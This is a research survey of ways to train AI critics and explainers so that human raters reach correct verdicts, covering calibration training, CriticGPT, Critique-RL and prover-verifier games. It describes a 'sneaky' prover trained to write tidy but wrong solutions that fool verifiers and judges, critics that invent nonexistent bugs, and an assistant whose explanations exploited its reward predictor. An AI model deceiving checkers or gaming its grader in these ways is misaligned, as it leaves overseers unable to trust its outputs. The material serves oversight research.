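1. **Learning to express confidence.** The original model wrote eight paragraphs in response to each of 10,000 requests. Claude 2 combined each set into one paragraph whose confidence statements reflected how often each claim appeared. If nearly all eight paragraphs named the same band, the summary called it very likely. The researchers then trained Llama 2 to imitate these summaries.
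2. **Building a reader.** Claude read paragraphs and made forecasts, and two smaller models learned to copy it. One lists the answers that a paragraph suggests, and the other gives each of them a probability.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model wrote paragraphs on topics from 40,000 trivia questions and received the log score of the copied reader's forecast. A penalty kept it from moving too far from the model produced by the first stage.

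The copied reader judges each answer separately, so its probabilities can add up to more than 1. A paragraph could then raise the reward by making several rival answers all look certain. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a penalty proportional to the distance between the sum and 1. They proved that with a large enough penalty, the true probabilities remain the only forecast with the highest expected reward.

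### Calibration improved and accuracy held

The main comparison was with a model that was rewarded during reinforcement learning for including the right answer in its paragraph (an own-answer reward). Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the reader's confidence in the top answer and the share of those answers that were right. The simulated reader here is Claude, and all the questions come from TriviaQA, which also supplied the training questions.

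| Model | Reader | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-answer reward | simulated | 63.3% | 0.367 |
| Imitated summaries only | simulated | 61.0% | 0.166 |
| Reader's log score | simulated | 64.7% | 0.108 |
| Own-answer reward | people | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Imitated summaries only | people | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Reader's log score | people | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The drop in calibration error from 0.367 to 0.108 overstates what the log-score reward achieved. The own-answer model's paragraphs never state a confidence level, so the researchers set the simulated reader's confidence to 1 for all of them, which makes the calibration error equal to the share of wrong answers. This is reasonable because people read those paragraphs in much the same way, but most of the improvement came from teaching the model to express doubt at all.

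Comparing the second and third rows for each reader is a fairer test of the reward, because the models in both rows state their confidence. With the simulated reader, the reward clearly reduced calibration error and raised accuracy by almost 4 points. With people, both measures changed in the same direction, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap for each.

Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. GPT-4, prompted with examples of similar summaries, led the simulated reader to the right answer 80% of the time, but its calibration error of 0.119 was about the same as the much weaker Llama model's. The paragraphs also improved calibration on other question sets, which is some evidence that the training transfers.

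### How closely simulated readers match people

Band and colleagues checked their simulated reader, Claude, against crowdworkers on 1,008 questions. For the model trained on the log score, people's confidence correlated with Claude's at 0.63. Their judgements of whether the top answer was right agreed with Claude's at a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. On a small sample that several workers rated, people agreed more closely with each other (0.89 and 0.85).

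Two features of the test made agreement easier. The researchers told the workers to read the paragraphs literally and ignore what they already knew. They also dropped five of the fifteen workers, whose agreement with Claude was below a kappa of 0.40. This is a sensible guard against careless work, but it also removes careful readers who interpreted phrases such as "fairly confident" differently from Claude. Many of the model's statements are plain percentages, which leave little room for interpretation.

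A developer who relied only on LACIE's listener would have overestimated the drop in accepted right answers, a side effect of training. The listener accepted 55% of Mistral's right answers after training, down from 76%, whereas the share that people accepted hardly moved, from 84% to 81%.

Language models are especially poor stand-ins for human readers when the task depends on what people don't know or fail to notice. *KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) scores a science news article by how much better readers answer questions after reading it than before. A language model told to act as a reader answered far too many questions correctly and never chose "I don't know". The researchers then had the model answer from a short summary of what a reader might remember and give a probability for every option, including "I don't know". This brought its overall mix of right, wrong and "don't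 know" answers close to that of people, but its predictions of which articles would teach people more were still weak, with a correlation of about 0.26.

They used the simulated reader to select training articles for a small news-writing model. People who read the resulting articles answered 88.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 85.5% for articles from an agentic news generator. Both groups' scores rose by nearly the same amount after reading, and the difference in gains was significant only after adjusting for how much each group had left to learn (p = 0.048). The human test didn't include a model trained on unselected articles, so the selection may not have caused the difference.

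Shu and colleagues tested whether real human decisions are worth collecting. They trained one predictor on 21,263 decisions by volunteers about whether a person or an AI had written a short text, and a second on the same number of decisions by a language model simulating the volunteers. Given the same explanations, the language model was right 76.4% of the time and people only 51.3%. The researchers then trained one assistant against each predictor and others with more familiar rewards, and tested them all on 1,277 new volunteers.

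| What the assistant's training rewarded | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predicted correct decisions by people | 63.8% |
| Predicted correct decisions by a language model | 55.2% |
| The assistant's own verdict | 54.7% |
| People's preference between explanations | 54.0% |
| Nothing (untrained assistant) | 51.2% |
| No explanation shown | 50.2% |

The assistant trained with the own-answer reward classified 85.6% of the texts correctly, but its readers did little better than chance. Readers preferred the explanations from the assistant trained on preference to the original ones 62% of the time, but those explanations didn't help them much either. Most assistants pointed to signs of human writing, such as slang or emotional language, even when an AI had written the text. The assistant trained on human decisions pointed to signs of AI writing in 81% of its explanations of AI texts, while every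 other assistant did so in less than 40%.

This experiment is the strongest evidence so far that a verdict-accuracy reward helps real readers more than the alternatives, because it also tested the approval and own-answer rewards on people. The volunteers were assigned at random, but not all the versions were on the website at the same time, so differences between visitors in different periods could have had some effect on the results. In a separate run of the whole procedure on political speeches, where readers guessed the speaker's party, accuracy rose from about 51% to 61.7%.

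Shu and colleagues list their use of the logarithm as a limitation, and it can lower readers' accuracy when the assistant is unsure. If the evidence gives a text a 70% chance of being AI-written, the expected log reward is highest when 70% of readers say "AI", which gives an expected accuracy of 58%. Expected accuracy would be highest, at 70%, if every reader said "AI".

The predictor also became less accurate on the assistant trained against it. It predicted that this assistant's readers would decide correctly 71.2% of the time, but they did so only 63.7% of the time. For assistants trained with other rewards, its predictions were either accurate or too low. Training evidently produced explanations that worked better on the predictor than on people. This is the same kind of error that lets a model exploit a weak grader, though here most of the gain was real.

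## How much do AI critiques help people find errors, and what were the critics rewarded for?

The people in Shu and colleagues' experiment judged a few lines of text at a time. Checking a long summary or a program is harder because the rater has to find an error before weighing it, and a critique can point to the error. In OpenAI's studies of summaries in 2022 and programs in 2024, people reported more flaws when they had model-written critiques. Neither critic's training depended on whether the people it helped reached the right verdict. OpenAI trained the first critic only to imitate human-written critiques, and rewarded the second for critiques that people rated highly.

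### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary that answered a question about a passage. One summary, for example, set a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft. Labelers worked alone in half of the reviews and saw up to eight critiques from the model in the other half. They could adopt, edit or ignore these critiques.

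Labelers found a flaw in 54% of the model-written summaries when working alone and in 78% when they had critiques. With critiques, their average rating of the summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. The largest increase was in minor errors. Nobody knew which summaries were really flawed, so the rise from 54% to 78% doesn't measure accuracy, and some labelers may have accepted complaints that were wrong.

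Another test came closer to measuring accuracy. Writers produced both an honest summary and a misleading one with a deliberately hidden flaw, which they recorded. Other labelers found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with AI critiques. The writers judged a similar share of the labelers' own critiques valid whether the labelers had worked alone (73%) or with help (71%). Assisted labelers listed more critiques, so the number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. These figures imply that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

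Every misleading summary contained a flaw, so this test could not measure how often critiques lead people to judge a good summary to be bad. Saunders and colleagues first tried having labelers compare answers, which is closer to giving a verdict, but found that task harder to work with.

The researchers also found that the model could detect flaws its critiques did not convey. The model had learned to estimate the probability that a summary was flawed. They compared using this estimate to pick the better of two summaries with using a person's judgment of whether the model's critique was valid and severe. The estimate picked better summaries, and its advantage did not shrink in larger models. Part of the advantage may have come from cues such as writing style, which don't identify a particular flaw. On addition problems and reading-comprehension exams, the critiques did better than the estimate.

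### Bugs inserted by hand

Summaries have no reliable labels, but a programmer can create code with a known error by inserting a bug. To train CriticGPT, the 2024 critic, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code written by ChatGPT. In one case, the original code created n separate empty lists. The contractor replaced it with a shorter expression that creates one list and refers to it n times, so an item added to one list appears in all of them. The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.

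Contractors could consult an existing critic and were supposed to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this requirement, but it still made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

A program with an inserted bug should fail review, so the correct verdict is known. The bug also gives people comparing critiques something definite to look for, and contractors agreed on the better of two critiques much more often when they had a description of it. Without the description, they had to work out whether an obscure complaint was true and whether the critique had missed something important. Critics trained without inserted bugs did far worse, although GPT-4, not people, judged that comparison.

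Inserted bugs also differ from the mistakes models make. They were more severe and harder to find than the natural errors that contractors had already caught in ChatGPT's code, and CriticGPT learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Unedited programs can't be assumed correct either, since ChatGPT may have made mistakes in them.

### From ratings to a reward

After inserting a bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the edited program. Three came from models, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on these points:

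- whether it pointed out the inserted bug
- whether it missed any clear and severe problems
- whether it contained a nitpick
- whether it contained a fake problem
- how concise it was
- how good it was overall, compared with the others

The rest of the training was standard RLHF with a reward model fitted to the overall rankings, so the critic was rewarded for writing critiques that contractors approved of. Contractors were harder to fool than ordinary raters because they knew about the inserted bug, and a critique that missed it could not easily pass as complete. But they had this advantage for only one bug, and still had to work out whether the critique's other complaints were real. They agreed with each other less on those complaints.

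The contractor in this training already knew the program was faulty, and nobody gave a verdict on it. A critique therefore could not be rewarded for changing an uninformed reader's mind.

### Longer critiques find more bugs and invent more

CriticGPT's critiques consist of quotations from the program, each followed by a comment. A critique with more comments is more likely to mention the inserted bug, but also more likely to contain a nitpick or a bug that does not exist.

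To control this trade-off without retraining the critic, the researchers added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search. CriticGPT writes four versions of a critique, the reward model picks the best two, and the procedure forces CriticGPT to continue each with another quotation from the code. Four rounds produce 28 candidates, and the search chooses the one with the highest value of

reward model score + λ × number of quotations.

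Suppose one critique has two quotations and a score of 3.0, and a longer one has five quotations and a score of 2.4. With λ = 0, the search chooses the shorter critique. With λ = 0.3, each quotation adds 0.3, so the totals are 3.6 and 3.9 and the search chooses the longer one. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would help raters most, because collecting data and training separately for each setting was too expensive.

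For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote critiques, typically spending about 50 minutes on each. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than these contractors did. On code with natural errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. About 60% of the time, they preferred critiques people wrote with CriticGPT's help to critiques people wrote alone.

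Contractors assisted by CriticGPT removed some of its nitpicks and invented bugs, but their critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. People working alone invented the fewest bugs. The assisted contractors started with CriticGPT's critique already filled in, and they mostly kept or deleted its comments and rarely added new ones. A contractor who changed nothing would have matched CriticGPT's thoroughness, so the comparison mainly measures how well people filter a critique.

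The paper's sample critiques include both real and invented bugs. One program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path started with that text. CriticGPT pointed out that files in a similarly named folder would also pass. In its critique of a short encryption program, CriticGPT described at least one bug that did not exist and ended by insisting that the issues needed fixing.

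McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of this difference could arise because the critic selected worse answers for review, and the researchers had no labels to confirm that the lower ratings were right.

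### Choosing the program that works

An experiment in the paper's appendix did measure raters' verdicts. McAleese and colleagues paired ChatGPT solutions to hard competition problems so that one program in each pair passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the working program without running either. Showing them a critique of each program improved their choices only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

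The researchers suspect that the test was unfair to the critic, because they had sampled many programs to find each hard pair but gave the critic only one attempt per program. They also used an early version of the critic, without the search. The result is therefore weak evidence against critiques in general, but it is the paper's only direct test of verdict accuracy. The paper's other results show gains in the quality of written critiques, which may not carry over to verdicts on hard problems.

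### Professional reviewers with an AI review in hand

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested working developers on 12 small programs into which they had inserted 48 problems. Most were maintenance issues, such as duplicated code, and the rest were functional defects. Twenty-nine developers wrote 72 reviews, some from scratch, some starting from a GPT-4 review, and some starting from a review that named every inserted problem. The researchers presented this complete review as AI-generated too.

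| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time taken (average) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Reviewer's confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The GPT-4 reviews contained 42% of the inserted problems on average, and developers who started from them found few others. They kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 listed and concentrated on the lines it mentioned. Most of the extra problems they reported were low-severity. In one case, GPT-4 missed that a function meant to convert numbers to base 16 used base 8. Even the complete review saved no time, probably because developers still had to understand and check each comment, though the differences in time were not statistically significant. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI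 review only after they have finished their own.

Review agents have since become much better at finding bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected real bugs, rather than inserting them, by taking ones that people had confirmed and fixed and tracing each to the code change that introduced it. By July 2026, the best agent identified the known bug in its top five comments for 71.9% of open-source changes, up from 47.7% in February. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowing the wider project. The test measures agents working alone. It also scores only whether they find the known bug, so an invented bug lowers an agent's score only if it pushes the known one out of the top five.

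In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations on open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI agents suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that human reviewers suggested. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that agents started ended after the first comment. Developers may have had good reasons to ignore valid suggestions, so the adoption rates don't measure how often the suggestions were wrong.

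*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), the same group's study of 1.02 million code changes, found that some kinds of review involving agents were associated with faster decisions but not with better review quality. It measured quality by warning signs, such as very large changes or missing descriptions, and did not count missed bugs. Neither the project records nor Yang and colleagues' benchmark can show whether reviewers decide correctly more often when they read an agent's comments.

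### What a verdict-accuracy reward would change

To train CriticGPT for verdict accuracy, developers would show its critiques to raters who don't know about the inserted bugs. The training set would also have to include working programs, because if every program had a bug, the critic could earn the full reward by writing something alarming about each one.

Rewarding verdict accuracy would also change the penalty for invented bugs. In CriticGPT's training, an invented bug lowered a critique's rating only if the contractor noticed it, and contractors could miss the most convincing ones. With the new reward, the critic would lose the whole reward if an invented bug led the rater to reject a working program, but would lose nothing if the rater recognized the bug as invented and accepted the program.

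When a program is faulty, however, a critic can earn the full reward by inventing a bug that persuades the rater to reject the program for the wrong reason. CriticGPT's rating form handles this case better because raters mark whether the critique found the inserted bug. Developers could combine the two approaches by having the rater name the bug and comparing the answer with the contractor's description.

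A verdict-accuracy reward would also settle how long a critique should be, which McAleese and colleagues had to leave open. Let s be the share of programs that are faulty. Suppose that adding one more speculative comment makes the rater reject an extra fraction g of the faulty programs and an extra fraction h of the working ones. The comment changes the rater's accuracy by

s × g − (1 − s) × h.

With g = 0.10 and h = 0.04, the comment raises accuracy by 3 percentage points if half the programs are faulty, but lowers it by 2.6 points if only a tenth are. A critic trained mostly on programs with inserted bugs would therefore learn to report too many bugs for a team whose code is mostly sound, unless the developers gave working programs more weight.

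False alarms are common even among reviewers that miss very few errors. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), language models that had to explain and fix the errors they found accepted 0.8% of buggy programs but rejected 16% of the correct programs in an audited set. If one submission in ten is buggy, these rates imply about 10 correct rejections and 14 false ones per 100 submissions. A human rater could overrule some of the false alarms, but the paper leaves measuring how long this would take to a future study.

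### Rewarding a critic for the corrected answer

Several newer critics do learn from known correct answers, but another model takes the place of the human reader. In *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a model called the actor attempts a mathematics problem. The critic judges the solution and gives feedback, and the actor tries again. Training updates only the critic.

A natural reward is 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 if it is not, but this made the critic too conservative: it helped the actor keep right answers but did little to correct wrong ones. Rewarding the improvement over the first answer had much the same effect, since the critic cannot change the first answer. A third reward gave 1 point for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer, and 0 if the final answer was wrong. This made the critic too aggressive, and the actor abandoned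 more of its right answers.

When the critic is unsure, the first and third rewards can favour different advice. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the first answer is right. If the critic urges a change, the actor corrects a wrong answer 30% of the time and keeps a right one 50% of the time, so the final answer is right 42% of the time. If the critic leaves the answer alone, it is right 60% of the time, so the first reward favours leaving it. Under the third reward, the critic earns an average of 0.18 points for urging a change and 0.12 for leaving the answer alone.

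Xi and colleagues found that, under all three rewards, the critic became better at judging either right answers or wrong ones but worse at judging the other kind. They therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic received an own-answer reward for its judgement of the actor's answer. In the second, it received 1 point for a correct revision and 0.2 for a correct judgement, with a penalty for moving too far from the critic produced by the first stage.

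The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition math problems. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards the critic for the outcome of the revision.

| Critic | Actor's final accuracy | Accuracy of critic's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Trained by imitation | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Critique-RL, first stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
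| Critique-RL, both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

The first stage alone greatly improved the critic's judgement but produced slightly fewer correct final answers than CTRL. *Critique-Coder* (2025) also rewards the critic based on its own answer when it judges programs.

### Why a correct revision is not a correct verdict

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses revisions to filter critiques. A weak model criticizes a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model revises it. The researchers keep the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness. They then use distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. Here, the stronger model learns to answer without the critique as it would if it could see it. This training makes the stronger model better at solving problems but does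 not train the critic.

Before any such training, critiques and revisions raised the stronger model's success rate on an instruction-following test from 61.6% to 72.1%. On hard science questions, the rate rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. The researchers also allowed 16 attempts per question and counted a success if any attempt was correct. They then used the same critique for every attempt, choosing one that had turned a right answer wrong if there was one.

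| 16 attempts per question | Instruction-following | Science |
|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| Ordinary critiques | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| Harmful critiques, where available | 88.0% | 83.3% |

Harmful critiques eliminated the gain on the science questions, but most of the gain remained on the instruction-following test. This suggests that much of the benefit on that test came from having a second try. The experiment had no condition in which the model revised without a critique, so it cannot separate the effect of the critique from the effect of a second try.

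Training on the filtered critiques also had mixed results. Average accuracy on a held-out set of science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but ended at 39.3%. On the instruction-following test, accuracy reached 68.7%, up from 61.6%.

A critic that is excellent at helping a model revise answers could still be a poor assistant for raters. The model can often solve much of the problem itself, so a hint may be enough, but a rater has to decide whether the existing answer is right and may be unable to use the hint. The following cases show how rewarding critics for better revisions can differ from rewarding them for correct verdicts.

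| Program | What happens after the critique | Revision reward | Verdict-accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | A hint to check empty lists lets the model fix the bug, but the rater cannot tell whether the bug exists and accepts the program | 1 | 0 |
| Faulty | An input that crashes the program convinces the rater, but the model's new version also fails | 0 | 1 |
| Working | The model ignores an invented bug, but the rater believes it and rejects the program | 1 | 0 |

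The third case is especially risky when a critic is trained only on revisions. If the model is good at ignoring false complaints, the critic isn't penalized for making them, even though they could mislead a less knowledgeable person.

A critique that includes a crashing input is useful to raters because they can check it by running the program. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trains a critic called Arbiter to produce such inputs along with a verdict and a diagnosis. Its training set contains 20,000 competition programs that an automatic judge had graded. Only 15% of them were fully correct, and nearly half of the faulty ones scored between 76 and 99, so they had passed most of the official tests despite their bugs.

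## Does training against a weaker checker make correct solutions easier to verify?

A solution to a math problem can rarely be checked as quickly as running a program to see whether an input crashes it, and the effort required depends on how the model wrote the solution. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check, then tested whether people could check them too. They call a solution legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any errors.

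Their method adapts the prover-verifier game, which Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. The prover is the assistant and the verifier is the rater. Unlike LACIE's listener, which stayed fixed during training, the verifier is also trained.

### A verifier and a prover with two roles

The prover wrote solutions to grade-school word problems with known numerical answers. Both the prover and the verifier came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The prover was instructed to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles, it earned the most for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but those solutions had to be right in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one.

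Training ran in rounds, and both models went back to their starting state at the beginning of each one:

1. **Training the verifier.** The verifier learned to score right solutions above wrong ones for the same problem, using the Bradley-Terry formula. Its examples came from the untrained prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
2. **Training the prover.** The prover wrote solutions in both roles, and reinforcement learning adjusted it using the verifier's scores and the ground-truth labels.
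3. **Updating the examples.** The researchers added the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data and started the next round.

Kirchner and colleagues wanted a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects any wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write (soundness). They proved that an idealized version of the game reaches equilibrium only when both conditions hold. Real models don't meet the proof's assumptions, so the researchers had to test how close training came to meeting the two conditions.

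Let V be the verifier's score for a solution, and V′ the same score minus the average for the batch of solutions written for that problem in that role. The reward that worked best was

- V′ for a right solution in the helpful role or a wrong one in the sneaky role, if V′ is above 0
- −V′ for a wrong solution in the helpful role or a right one in the sneaky role, if V′ is above 0
- −1 for any solution whose V′ is 0 or below.

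### One round with made-up scores

In one of the problems, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. Suppose the prover writes the same four solutions in each role, and the verifier's scores average 0.7.

| Solution | Answer | V | V′ | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear steps | 45 | 2.0 | +1.3 | +1.3 | −1.3 |
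| Rambling but right | 45 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |
| Clear steps, but 5 × 9 = 36 | 36 | 1.2 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Incoherent | 20 | −0.8 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

A reward based only on the model's own answer would treat the two correct solutions as equally good. This training favors the clear one in the helpful role and the tidy solution with a multiplication error in the sneaky role. The flawed solution resembles a real example in OpenAI's 2024 summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs*.

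Suppose further training in the sneaky role produces a wrong solution that scores 2.4, compared with 2.0 for the clear right solution. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the clear solution a 1 / (1 + e^0.4), or 40%, chance of being the right one of the pair. In the next round, the verifier trains on both solutions with their correct labels. If that lowers the wrong solution's score to −0.5, the chance rises to 92%.

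Without the sneaky role, the verifier would learn mainly from the prover's accidental mistakes, many of which look untidy. It could then score solutions by their tidiness and ignore the arithmetic, and the helpful prover would only need to write tidily. The sneaky prover makes that cue useless by writing tidy solutions with wrong arithmetic. The verifier then has to rely on the arithmetic, which rewards the helpful prover for making each calculation easy for a small model to follow.

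This works only if the two roles produce similar-looking text. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to their theory, one that gave V for a solution that suited the role and −2 for any other. It worked less well, apparently because the two roles quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell right solutions from wrong ones by style alone.

With the better reward, the sneaky prover generally needed more training in each round to find convincing wrong solutions. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced degenerate solutions. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, possibly because the prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself.

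### How people judged the solutions

In the main human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was right, without paper or a calculator. They made 15,983 judgements. The researchers used one right and one wrong solution from each model for each problem, so a judge who accepted everything would score about 50%. They left out problems for which a model had produced only right or only wrong solutions. They also left out four contractors who did no better than chance.

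Some of the solutions came from a prover trained only for correct answers. During training, its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answers were right. According to OpenAI, judges made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones. The judges' accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where a human check would be most useful.

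Over the rounds, judges became faster and more accurate at evaluating the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, many more of its solutions were right than the starting model's, and they were about as easy to judge, so the game preserved legibility but didn't increase it. The reported accuracy combines right and wrong solutions, so it doesn't show how much easier the right ones became to verify.

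Judges' accuracy for the sneaky prover started fairly high and fell over the rounds. This result comes from a pilot study with only ten judges, who had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could have caused the decline, and Kirchner and colleagues describe the study as potentially flawed.

The solutions suggest that the errors became harder to find. When GPT-4 scored small portions of the solutions, the average score rose over the rounds while the lowest score stayed very low, so the solutions became sounder overall but still contained a serious flaw. One late example calculates the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. It divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 gallons instead of 2.875, which means buying four gallons instead of three. The rest of the calculation is correct.

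The pilot also tested a version without roles, in which the prover earned the verifier's score whether or not the solution was right. This is an approval reward with a grader that the researchers retrain after each round. The verifier generally became harder to exploit, but judges' accuracy showed no significant change over three rounds. With so few judges, this is weak evidence that retraining the grader isn't enough by itself to improve their accuracy.

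### The accuracy cost

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. OpenAI reports that training with the game raised accuracy half as much as training only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives final accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only prover. Together, these figures imply a starting accuracy of about 40%.

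The reward may have contributed. In the example above, the helpful prover gets a higher reward for the convincing wrong answer (−0.5) than for the rambling right one (−1). The two provers also share one set of weights, and the researchers suspect this is why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round.

The comparison may overstate how much accuracy is lost by training for legibility, because stopping the correctness-only training earlier would have given a less accurate but more legible model. Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. They suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to turn its work into a readable proof.

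### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee tried this approach. They first trained a solver based on Llama 2 7B with an own-answer reward, then stopped updating it. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's work for a smaller verifier to check. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer, even if that answer was wrong. In its sneaky role, it saw the correct answer and had to argue for a different one.

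| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Trained solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Older method, one model solving and explaining | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system was bound to be almost as accurate as the solver. A translator that copied the solver's work word for word would also have scored 57.0%. The result shows that rewriting need not reduce accuracy, but it is not evidence that the rewritten solutions are easier to check.

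The 22.3% figure probably exaggerates how much the original method reduces accuracy. Kim and Lee reproduced that method with different models and changed parts of the training. Their setup also didn't let the single model reason before writing its proof, which they acknowledge could be another main cause of the low accuracy.

Kim and Lee didn't run a human study, and one of their sample solutions shows why that matters. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, for a total of 168. The trained solver writes out 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculates 126 and then gives the answer as 168, leaving out the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps and answers 126. Kim and Lee say the faithful version "gets straight to the point", but a hurried reader could easily reject it because only the wrong answer matches the last line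 of the working.

### How close this comes to a verdict-accuracy reward

A verdict-accuracy reward would rank the solutions to the age problem differently. If the verifier accepts every solution with an above-average score, it correctly accepts the clear right solution and correctly rejects the incoherent one, so both would earn the full reward. The helpful role gets −1 for the incoherent solution, which avoids the loophole in LACIE's ranking of giving full credit to rejected wrong answers. The helpful reward is better described as approval that depends on correctness. The sneaky role earns the most by causing wrong verdicts.

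Kim and Lee's translator could safely train on verdict accuracy, because it has to keep the solver's answer. Their reward comes close to that. When the solver is right, the faithful translator earns more for a more convincing explanation. When the solver is wrong, an above-average verifier score of V′ earns −V′, but any score at or below the average earns −2. They scaled the scores in each batch of four to unit variance, so V′ can't exceed about 1.7 and −V′ is always better than −2. The translator therefore still earns more when it makes a wrong answer score slightly above average than when it makes the verifier distrust that answer.

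The verifier also learns, so its accuracy could rise because it checks better rather than because the solutions are clearer. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, ran into a related problem when they trained verifiers to decide whether Python programs contained inserted bugs. In their main game, the prover earned more whenever the verifier accepted a program, so only the verifier's reward depended on accuracy. The best versions of the game raised accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. A more stable training procedure then greatly improved the verifier trained alone but had little effect on the others, so part of the original advantage came from comparing them with a poorly trained verifier. The human judges in Kirchner and colleagues' study received no training or feedback, so their results are better evidence about the solutions themselves.

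In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by using a fixed reader. They cut off a model's reasoning after 30–90% of its length and gave it to a smaller model to finish. The larger model earned 1 point if the smaller one reached the known answer, 0.1 if its own answer was right, and a separate reward for formatting. Compared with training on correct answers alone, this raised a Qwen model's accuracy on a set of math problems from 76.2% to 77.0%, but lowered a Llama model's from 50.0% to 45.0%. The smaller model completed solutions rather than judging them, so the reward doesn't directly encourage reasoning in which errors are easy to spot.

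All of these methods use labels for every training problem. The prover-verifier games need them to train the verifier and to decide which solutions suit each role. Kirchner and colleagues didn't test whether legibility carries over to problems without labels.

### Where a weak checker can help

School mathematics suits this kind of training because a reader can check most steps using only the text. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, compared 12 open models on mathematics, law-school logic puzzles and graduate-level science. They gave weaker models increasingly long portions of each model's correct reasoning and measured how often the weaker models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to the weaker models (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, ranked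 eleventh for usefulness.

Roytburg and colleagues then asked weak models to judge whether complete solutions were right. In mathematics, the weak models rejected correct solutions less often when these came from models whose reasoning had been more useful in the first test. In science, that relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. They attribute this to missing knowledge, since a small model can recheck a multiplication but can't work out from the text whether a scientific claim is true. They didn't test people, though a human rater who lacks the relevant facts would face a similar difficulty.

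## What happens in debate when a debater is paid for the judge's accuracy instead of for winning?

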